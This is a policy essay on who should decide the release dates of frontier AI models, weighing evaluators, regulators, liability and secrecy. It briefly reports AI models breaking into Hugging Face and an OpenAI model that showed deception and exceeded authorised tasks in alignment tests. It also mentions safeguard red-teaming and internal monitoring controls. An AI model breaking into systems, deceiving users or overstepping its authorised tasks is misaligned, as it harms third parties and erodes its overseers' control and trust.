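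The FDA employed more than 18,000 people in 2024, but it also covers food, medical devices and thousands of existing drugs, so a regulator of five AI developers would need only a small fraction of that staff. The FDA's funding is a more useful precedent than its staffing. In fiscal 2026 the agency charged about $4.7 million to review a typical new drug, nearly half of CAISI's annual budget. The same fee for 20 AI models would raise $94 million, close to the figure in Obernolte's amendment. However, an agency that depends on fees may feel pressure to please the companies that pay them.

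Britain's AI Security Institute shows what more money buys. It lists priority access to more than £1.5 billion of public computing equipment among its resources, and it has recruited senior staff from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the intelligence agency GCHQ. In October the government announced the institute's additional funding, together with £100 million for a national AI Biosecurity Lab, according to *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* in Hürriyet Daily News.

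The British institute's top salary for most staff is about $195,000, almost the same as the usual American limit. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that many of its employees turned down multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies for what some call a government "tour of duty". So low pay doesn't rule out a strong team, but the team may depend on people who plan to leave after a few years. The institute also receives no information about how companies train their leading models.

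The European Commission has the legal power that Britain lacks, but it still buys outside expertise. In 2025 it offered about €9 million in contracts for technical help with AI safety, and METR lists technical assistance to the AI Office among its work.

### How long a serious evaluation takes

Some evaluations take hours and others take months, so whether 30 days is enough depends on what officials want to learn.

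| Work | Time | Would it fit in 30 days? |
|---|---|---|
| AISI coaxes hacking tips from a new ChatGPT model | About six hours | Yes |
| AISI publishes findings on Mythos Preview | Six days after Anthropic's announcement | Yes, with tests already built |
| Six testers spend 1,000 hours in total attacking safeguards | About four weeks of full-time work | Only just |
| Novices attempt laboratory tasks with and without AI | Eight weeks in the laboratory, plus recruitment and analysis | No |
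| METR assesses how far AI is speeding up research at Anthropic | Over 11 weeks | No |

One successful attack proves that a safeguard fails, but gaining confidence that a safeguard works takes far longer. A 30-day review is therefore better at finding reasons to extend a hold than at showing that a model is safe.

Testers also need to have hard enough tasks ready before the model arrives. METR (2026) ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks before the June launch, hoping to quickly establish an upper limit on the model's abilities. It couldn't, and concluded that it would need to build harder tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported that capabilities relevant to AI research were becoming harder to measure as they improved.

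More staff can shorten some evaluations but not others. METR's work at Anthropic took roughly 28 person-weeks, the equivalent of about two and a half people working full-time. Six or seven people could in theory have done it in 30 days. Extra staff would not shorten an eight-week laboratory trial, so officials would have to run such trials on earlier models and judge how much the new model's capabilities differed.

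Computing costs may also become a limit. AISI warned in July that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive", according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026).

### Federally funded research centres

The United States already has institutions that do secret technical work for the government without being part of it. These federally funded research and development centres are non-profit or university-run organisations that work mainly for one sponsoring agency. The Federation of American Scientists proposes that the Defense Department appoint some of them to assess frontier models. Its candidates include a national security centre run by the non-profit MITRE, MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, which houses CERT/CC.

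These centres have secure buildings and experience with the agencies that the executive order put in charge of benchmarking. Their sponsoring agreements restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from the developers. They also aren't bound by civil-service pay scales. The federation accepts that another assessor would add time and cost, but considers both manageable because the contracts already exist.

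Their independence from government is weaker. A centre that relies on the Defense Department for most of its income may hesitate to tell the department that its threshold is wrong. The department was also in a public dispute with Anthropic in 2026, so the company could reasonably doubt that a department-funded assessor would treat it fairly. A joint panel with centres sponsored by other departments would reduce that problem. It would also fill a gap in expertise, since the federation's candidates are strongest in computing and the Department of Homeland Security already sponsors a biological defence research centre.

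### Licensed private auditors

Private auditors could expand faster than a government agency, and a company could hire them as its models needed testing. Their main weakness is that the company they test also hires them. In *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), the Federation of American Scientists objects that claims about AI safety still rest on tests by the developers or by assessors the developers chose. The federation proposes a body to accredit assessors and give them independent funding.

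Pollution auditing provides good evidence that the source of an auditor's pay matters. Factories in Gujarat, India, used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) describes an experiment that changed this for a random group of factories. Auditors in this group were assigned at random and received a fixed fee from a central fund, and other teams rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely than ordinary auditors to report a polluting factory as compliant, and the factories they audited reduced their pollution.

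An AI regulator could easily copy the random assignment and the central fund. Rechecking would be harder, because two honest teams who attack the same safeguards may find different weaknesses, while two people who measure the same chimney should get similar readings.

An auditor may also do other business with the developers it audits. CAISI's partnership with the data company Scale AI is an example. In October Scale published DualChem, a benchmark meant to help agencies judge the risk of AI models in chemistry, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). Meta, which builds frontier models, bought 49% of Scale in 2025. A regulator would want someone else to check the benchmark before using it to hold back a model from one of Meta's rivals, though Meta's stake doesn't make it a bad benchmark.

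A regulator that licenses auditors still needs staff who could do the audits themselves, or it will know too little to question the auditors. In aviation, for example, the FAA let about 1,500 Boeing employees do certification work on its behalf, with a few dozen of its own staff overseeing them. After two crashes of the 737 MAX killed 346 people, investigators found that FAA officials had not fully understood the flight-control software involved.

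### Evaluators inside the company

Embedded evaluators work alongside a company's staff and use its internal tools, instead of receiving a finished model shortly before launch. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests on the final version could not have caught the behaviour behind the Hugging Face break-in, which arose much earlier in development. Outsiders who see only the model also can't tell whether the company monitors all its internal uses. Apollo has an interest in this argument because it wants to do such work itself, but the timing of the incident supports the argument.

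Anthropic's arrangement with METR is the most developed example. The company has given six METR employees equipment and desks in its offices, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). It also works with Accenture and with SecureBio, a non-profit specialising in biological risks. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists what evaluators need, including expertise in how tests go wrong and independence from the company, which rules out owning its shares.

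METR's first large assessment with high access ran from 12 August to 29 October. It held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on computing, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment but accepted free use of Anthropic's models, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at about twice the earlier rate on well-specified tasks, though it would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or three times.

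The public can't check how METR reached that figure. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. When a committee of the British Parliament asked about the redactions, the company refused to give it the full report. Replying for the company in *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, White (2026) said the details could help other developers move faster, and accepted that withholding them "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work".

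Anthropic has a fair reason to hide training secrets from rivals, but it does not need to hide them from a regulator. Officials with a legal duty of secrecy could read the full report and publish only their decision. The public would still have to trust the officials, but the company would no longer control what the officials see.

METR's access let it disagree with Anthropic. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models in use on 15 July was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. An outside team would be much less convincing if it published only praise.

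Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, thinks the arrangement still fails as a check, because METR has too few staff and Anthropic can withdraw its access at any time. He also doubts METR's independence. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those companies' staff. Gyges argues that the rules for financial auditors would disqualify some of METR's staff. Accenture has a more conventional conflict of interest, because it has a commercial partnership with Anthropic to bring Claude to businesses.

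The most serious objection seems to be that a developer can revoke evaluators' access, and a law could largely address it. Amodei compares embedded evaluators to bank supervisors, who work inside large banks, which can't remove them. If evaluators had that protection, a developer would have less power to punish an unwelcome finding. The law could also require evaluators to rotate between companies every few years, so that they don't start seeing a company's staff as colleagues.

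Developers could still mislead evaluators who are protected from dismissal. After an earlier review of an Anthropic risk report, METR acknowledged that it had taken many of the company's answers on trust, and that its methods would not hold up if a developer tried to game them. A regulator could reduce this risk by giving evaluators direct access to records and making it an offence to give them false information.

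Attackers also have reason to target evaluators who know about unreleased models. METR (2026) limits this knowledge to the researchers directly involved, who refer to the models by code names, but it still disclosed two security incidents this year. In March, attackers stole a key that gave them paid access to public models. In May, others probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through an endpoint that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive, but considered both incidents near misses. A regulator that relied on ten such groups would have ten sets of systems to secure.

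### The NSA as standard-setter and judge

The Federation of American Scientists objects that the executive order lets the NSA director both set the standard for a covered frontier model and decide which models meet it. If the agency bases its threshold on a faulty test, it will apply the same test to each new model and not notice the fault.

The NSA also has its own interest in these models. It protects American systems but also breaks into foreign ones, sometimes through unpatched flaws that a model could help it find. The agency might therefore want early access to more models than public safety requires, or want fewer defenders to have a model that could help them patch the flaws it uses. There is no public evidence that either concern has affected a decision, but with a secret threshold, such evidence might not exist even if one had.

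Supporters of the arrangement can reply that only the NSA knows enough to do the job. It knows which flaws foreign intelligence services exploit and which tools they already have. A test that ignored this could hold back a model because of abilities that every serious adversary already has. Splitting the work between agencies would also spread the secrets more widely and use up some of the 30 days.

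It isn't unusual for one agency to both write standards and apply them. The FDA does this for drugs, but it publishes its standards and usually its reasons, often consults outside experts in public, and has to defend its decisions in court. The NSA's benchmark isn't subject to any of these checks.

The NSA's secret knowledge is a good reason for it to help write the tests, but a weaker reason for letting it score them alone. The research centres that the federation proposes could rescore a sample of each model's results and report disagreements to a second official. If the NSA scored a model just above the threshold and the centre scored it just below, that official, who would have written neither test, would decide. This would delay the decision by a few days, and only in close cases.

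### How well people predict AI

A regulator has to forecast at least when a model will reach a dangerous capability and when rivals will match it. Past forecasts of capabilities have been poor. In 2021 the statistician Jacob Steinhardt commissioned professional forecasts of AI progress. The forecasters expected the best model to score about 13% on a set of competition mathematics problems by June 2022, but it scored 50%.

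In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, participants estimated the chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI specialists put it at 8.6%, and superforecasters, who had excellent forecasting records on other subjects, at 2.3%. Models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the standard in July 2025.

Specialists in biology have also underestimated how quickly AI would improve. In a later survey by the institute, most experts and superforecasters did not expect AI to match a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test until after 2030. A model had done so by April 2025. A health agency that had planned its defences around that forecast would have been at least five years late.

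Some forecasts have underestimated the pace of AI progress, but *AI 2027*, a scenario that Lifland helped write in April 2025, overestimated it. The scenario predicted very fast progress. When he and his co-authors checked it against events at the end of the year, they found that AI had moved at roughly two-thirds of the predicted pace.

Extending a trend line often gives a better forecast than asking for opinions, but trends change. METR estimates that Anthropic's models made about as much progress in the year to October 2026 as they would have made in two years at the earlier rate. Someone who extended the old trend in October 2025 would have expected that level of ability about a year later than it arrived.

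Forecasts of rivals' releases may be easier to improve, because forecasters soon learn whether they were right. A regulator could ask several teams each month for the probability that an open-weight model will match a given hosted model within 60, 120 and 180 days, then score their answers. At the current rate of releases, the regulator would have a useful record within a year. It could then give more weight to the most accurate teams, including any that had beaten its own analysts.

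## Who should set the release date

Even a regulator with good testers and forecasters could be the wrong body to choose a release date. People disagree about who should make the final decision, and their proposals fall into four broad groups.

| Position | Who supports it | Hardest objection |
|---|---|---|
| The developer decides | David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser; Castro, of the Center for Data Innovation | Outsiders bear most of the harm |
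| The developer decides, under disclosure and liability rules | California and New York, in their frontier AI laws | Lawsuits come after the damage |
| A regulator may object within a deadline | De Mooy | If officials are late, a dangerous model may get out for good |
| A regulator must approve | Kevin Hassett of the White House, who floated the idea in May | Queues, and a veto that officials could use against companies they dislike |

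Amodei's proposals fall between the last two positions, because he wants mandatory testing and a government power to block a release. The proposals in a September letter to the Senate also fall between them. ARI (2026), an advocacy group, and a coalition that included Consumer Reports and the Institute for Family Studies asked for binding government safety standards and independent examination of models before companies deploy them.

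In 2026 the United States had something close to an approval system without written rules, and think tanks on both the left and the right objected to it. The Center for American Progress, on the left, calls the government's framework "voluntary" in name only. On the right, the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) calls it an involuntary licensing regime and says that nobody, including the administration, knows the requirements. That criticism is compatible with any of the four positions.

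### Who pays when a model does harm

The main argument for public control is that people other than the developers would suffer most of the harm a release can cause. If criminals use a model to shut down a hospital, the patients are harmed, and they never agreed to the risk.

In the delay model's main example, a day of attacks at the start does four times as much harm as a day of delay, and the best delay for society is 120 days. Suppose the developer sets the date and bears half the harm from delay, through lost sales, but only a tenth of the harm from attacks, through lawsuits and a damaged reputation. It would then lose 0.4 units from a day of attacks at the start and 0.5 units from a day of delay, so it would release the model at once.

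Competition makes waiting even less attractive for the developer. If a customer signs up with a rival instead of waiting, the developer loses the sale, but society loses little because the customer still gets a model. The developer's loss from a delay can therefore be much larger than its share of society's loss. In his September essay, Amodei warned that commercial incentives could spur a "race to the bottom".

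Governments also know about some threats that developers can't see, such as a foreign intelligence service's plans. Officials could brief the company and let it decide when to release the model, but that would be enough only if the company were willing to lose sales by delaying the release.

### Do developers wait unprompted?

Developers sometimes delay releases themselves. Amodei told an audience at CFR, an American foreign-policy think tank, that Anthropic had delayed the first version of Claude by about six months because it was unsure how safe the model was. OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, about four months before Claude went on sale, so Anthropic gave up a chance to be first.

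In September 2026, OpenAI also shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. Reuters reported that the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, and the Wall Street Journal described more deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks. OpenAI released a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

The GPT-6.1 decision shows that OpenAI will give up a launch date over a safety problem. But an agent that deceives its users and exceeds its instructions is also a worse product, so the company had a commercial reason to wait. A model that is excellent at hacking may please every customer and still harm other people. The GPT-6.1 case is therefore weaker evidence of whether a company would delay a dual-use model that works as intended.

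In his November essay, Amodei describes three different delays at Anthropic. Some press reports conflated them, but Amodei distinguishes them in the passages quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (Johnson and StanislavKrym, 2026).

| What Anthropic delayed | Stated reason | Who or what had to wait |
|---|---|---|
| General release of new frontier models | Its misuse classifiers were not yet good enough for more capable models | Customers |
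| Full internal use of one frontier model | More testing, and stronger monitoring and controls | Anthropic's own staff |
| Pretraining of the next model, by at least six weeks | Better security for the weights and better alignment | A model that doesn't exist yet |

Of these measures, only the paused releases involved holding back finished models because of concerns about misuse, so they are the best evidence that a developer will voluntarily delay a dual-use model. The limit on internal use mainly reduces the risk that a model acts on its own inside the company.

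Outsiders can't easily tell how much difference any of these delays made. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining one generation of models and would have used its computers for the later stages of training anyway. Another commenter replied that someone would probably blow the whistle if such a public statement were a cover for racing ahead. Evaluators with access to the company's plans and computing records could check.

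The delays were at least partly a response to earlier events. They followed the June order against Anthropic, a summer of incidents with AI agents, and an election in which many voters turned against the industry. OpenAI also paused part of its training for two weeks in the summer, but only after its models had broken into Hugging Face.

A company under more financial or competitive pressure than Anthropic might behave differently. Anthropic announced its delays 11 days after its stock market debut, which followed the largest initial public offering on record. The offering raised $81 billion, according to Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. A company that was running out of money might not survive a six-week delay. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart.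 A company three months ahead would keep about half its lead after such a delay, but a company one month ahead would fall behind.

Amodei argues that good behaviour can spread through what he calls a "Race to the Top". When recruits choose Anthropic because of a safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, which he says then become much more interested in the practice. This probably works best when the burden of a practice is small compared with the benefit of the staff it attracts. But a company that holds a model back for a long time can lose its lead, and Amodei admits that the strategy works best for the leading company, even though staying in the lead also speeds up the whole field.

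One company that refuses to wait can undo the restraint of the others. If each of five developers has a 90% chance of holding back a model it should hold back, the chance that all five do so is 59% (0.9⁵). Amodei accepts this point. In a passage Stanton quotes, he writes that nobody should trust self-regulation "as a complete solution", even if most companies operate safely.

### Disclosure and liability

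A law could let the developer choose the release date but make it pay for the resulting harm. In the example above, a developer that had to pay for half the harm would compare 2 units of harm with 0.5 units of lost sales. It would hold the model for 120 days, which is also the best hold for society, and no official would have to test the model or pick a date.

In practice, the developer would rarely pay that much. Victims of a cyberattack may never learn which model the attackers used. If they could trace only one attack in five and the developer paid in full for the traced attacks, it would choose a hold of about 41 days. A small developer might also go bankrupt long before it had paid for a major attack. Compensation also can't reverse some harms, such as deaths in an epidemic.

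Disclosure lets outsiders see what a company tested and promised before the launch, but a company can still publish a weak plan, follow it and release a dangerous model.

Amodei wants both liability and regulation. He would keep companies responsible for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, even if they had complied with every AI law. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees that liability is vital but isn't enough on its own, because the incentives are misaligned. Both could be right about liability for a large hosted service, whose owner has money and keeps records of use. Liability is much weaker for open weights, since the developer can't see who used them or how someone changed them.

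### Queues, knowledge and foreign rivals

David Sacks, a venture capitalist, says a regulator would become a "DMV for AI", after the state offices where Americans queue for driving licences. He expects long queues for testing and a handicap for the United States, because China won't adopt the same constraints (Kahn, 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'*).

Kahn replies that regulated industries can still be competitive. San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants, and all of them must follow food safety rules. The comparison weakens the claim that any regulation leaves only a few companies in the market, but it doesn't address the point about queues. A restaurant that opens a month late can still serve the same menu, while a frontier model released a month late may lose much of its lead.

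A deadline for objections deals with the queue more directly, because the developer can launch if officials miss it. Launching by default is too risky for open weights, so it makes more sense to require approval for them and give officials a legal deadline to decide.

Officials would usually know less about a model than the people who built it. Drug regulators handle the same problem by making drug companies supply the evidence. An AI regulator could do this too, but it would need enough skill to spot a missing test. It would also have to combine the developer's evidence with facts the developer may not have, such as how quickly hospitals install patches.

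The effect on competition with China depends on what a rule stops. A 30-day hold on release costs a company a month of sales, but the company can keep using the model and training the next one. A ban on internal use or training would slow its research as well. Lost sales still matter because revenue helps pay for computing power. Amodei thinks the United States can adopt domestic rules and stay competitive if it also blocks exports of chips and chip-making equipment to China, stops Chinese companies from renting data centres remotely, and protects model weights. These conditions are demanding, and a government that adopted the domestic rules without them would take a larger risk.

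Critics also object that a hold deprives defenders of tools, but early access for defenders largely answers that.

### Favouritism with and without a law

In May, before any government had held up a release, Castro warned that once companies need permission to release a model, "technical decisions inevitably become political ones". He argued that Anthropic's dispute with the Defense Department over military use of its models would have gone very differently if officials could have held up all of the company's commercial releases. He added that former national security officials already have to submit their manuscripts for review, a narrow system that has produced years of disputes over delays and restrictions.

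The next month, the Commerce Department took Anthropic's two newest models off the market. Dean Ball, who worked on AI policy in the Trump White House, couldn't tell whether the motive was "lawfare against Anthropic in particular" or extreme concern about national security, according to the law firm Steptoe.

That supports Castro's fear that officials might misuse a power over releases. But it also weakens his case for leaving such a power out of the law, because officials did not need one in June. Castro saw that the government could impose limits through its contracts with AI companies instead of through formal regulation.

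A narrow law could make favouritism harder by letting officials delay a model's release only because of its hacking or biological abilities, requiring written reasons, and giving the company a quick appeal. These limits would also guard against censorship. Without them, an official could offer to clear a model if the company changed how it answers questions about the president. The company might agree in order to keep its launch date, without the public ever learning of the bargain.

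Even a good law wouldn't remove politics from the decision. The government's AI testing staff have begun reporting informally to the White House, according to PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety are reporting* (2026). The staff would be more independent if their agency's head had a fixed term and protection from dismissal.

Officials can also show favouritism in choosing the first users. Steptoe reports that about 20 organisations approved by the White House got GPT-5.6 at first, with no public list and no way to apply. A bank that wanted to test its own systems with GPT-5.6 had no criteria it could meet to get access. CEI, a free-market think tank, praised the June order for rejecting licensing in *Trump EO on AI recognizes innovation imperative but leaves room for overreach*, but saw the order's provision for trusted partners as expanding the government's role.

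### Who benefits from a secret framework

The White House's framework for testing models raises a similar problem for developers. In September, more than 25 groups from left and right, led by Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for Democracy and Technology, called for the framework's publication, Stan reports. Hale (2026), in *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*, reported a lawsuit against federal agencies the same month. Democrats were still pressing for answers in October, according to Gold (2026), in *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework*.

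Companies that have read the framework can prepare for its requirements. For example, if a developer knows it will have to show how quickly it can block a jailbreak, it can build and test its response system while the model is still in training. If it learns of the requirement only when it submits the model, it may have to start then and lose two months of sales.

The advantage is limited because few small companies build models strong enough for the order to cover. It matters more for developers of open-weight models. They can't add monitoring after release, so they need to know before publication whether the government expects some other safeguard.

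Security is a reason to keep some of the framework secret. A hostile government could learn from a detailed threshold which attacks American officials fear most, and a developer could use it to train a model to score just below the line. But several large companies have already seen the framework, and each has many employees who could leak it. If officials can safely share information with competing companies, it is probably not among the secrets that most need protecting.

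De Mooy argues that a review's technical findings can stay classified, but its existence, length and outcome should not. She would have the government publish yearly figures on how many models it reviewed, how long each review took and how it ended. The government would also promptly announce any restriction that resulted from a review and the basis for it. With these figures, outsiders could notice if one company's reviews always took three times as long as everyone else's, even without seeing the tests.

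### Commercial interests in the rules

Nearly everyone who proposes a rule for releases would gain or lose money from it. Sacks accuses Amodei of "regulatory capture", meaning that Anthropic uses fear of AI to get rules that only it can easily follow. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) supports stronger government enforcement, but he also thinks that Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic, partly because they would make rivals do the testing and auditing that it already does.

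Amodei replies that Anthropic tries to write proposals that slow down the leading companies, including itself, and help smaller ones. Many of the rules it has supported exempt developers below a certain level of revenue or training spending. But Lawfare notes that startups dispute whether such exemptions spare them the costs of compliance. For example, a startup that builds its product on Claude or GPT may still lose access to the model when the government orders a hold.

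Critics of regulation also have financial interests. Venture capitalists can profit when the companies they back face fewer rules, and developers of open-weight models gain customers when officials hold back a competing hosted model.

This is a reason to ask how much each rule would burden each company, though it doesn't show that any proposal is wrong. For instance, a requirement to hire outside testers would add little expense for a company that already has them, but would be expensive for a new company. A 60-day hold on the strongest models would most burden the leading developer, which in 2026 was often Anthropic.

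### Regulating companies instead of models

Before the government's holds began, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argued in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that the law should instead cover large AI developers, regardless of how each of their models scores. The rules could apply, for example, to any company whose yearly spending on AI research passes a set amount. Ball and Ramakrishnan estimate that five to ten American companies build frontier systems. Financial regulators often regulate companies this way because banks and insurers change their products faster than lawmakers can define them.

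A main objection to model-based rules is that training compute, the usual trigger, is a poor guide to danger. In 2024 OpenAI's small o1-mini model beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics, yet it almost certainly used less compute than the threshold in a bill that California's governor vetoed that year. Compute is also hard to count. If a training run fails and the company restarts it from an earlier copy, it is unclear whether the repeated work should count twice, and companies would have a reason to choose whichever answer kept them below the threshold.

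Ball and Ramakrishnan's approach could support a rule for release dates, though they don't propose a particular one. A regulator could inspect each large developer's testing, security and monitoring year-round. The developer would give notice of each launch and could go ahead unless officials objected by the deadline. If ten companies each released four models a year, officials would need to know ten companies well, and could fully review only the few of the forty launches that worried them. Because the duties would apply to the company all the time, they could also cover internal use and updates, which a rule triggered by new releases misses.

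The approach has two weaknesses. Officials who spend years inside the same few companies may come to trust them too much and treat a newcomer's model with more suspicion than it deserves. A spending threshold can also miss a small company with a dangerous product. It could download a strong open-weight model, spend a few million dollars training it to write exploits, and publish the result without coming near the threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that some requirements could depend on a model's properties. A law could therefore add a second trigger for anyone who plans to publish a model's weights, based on how well the model performs in tests of hacking or biology.
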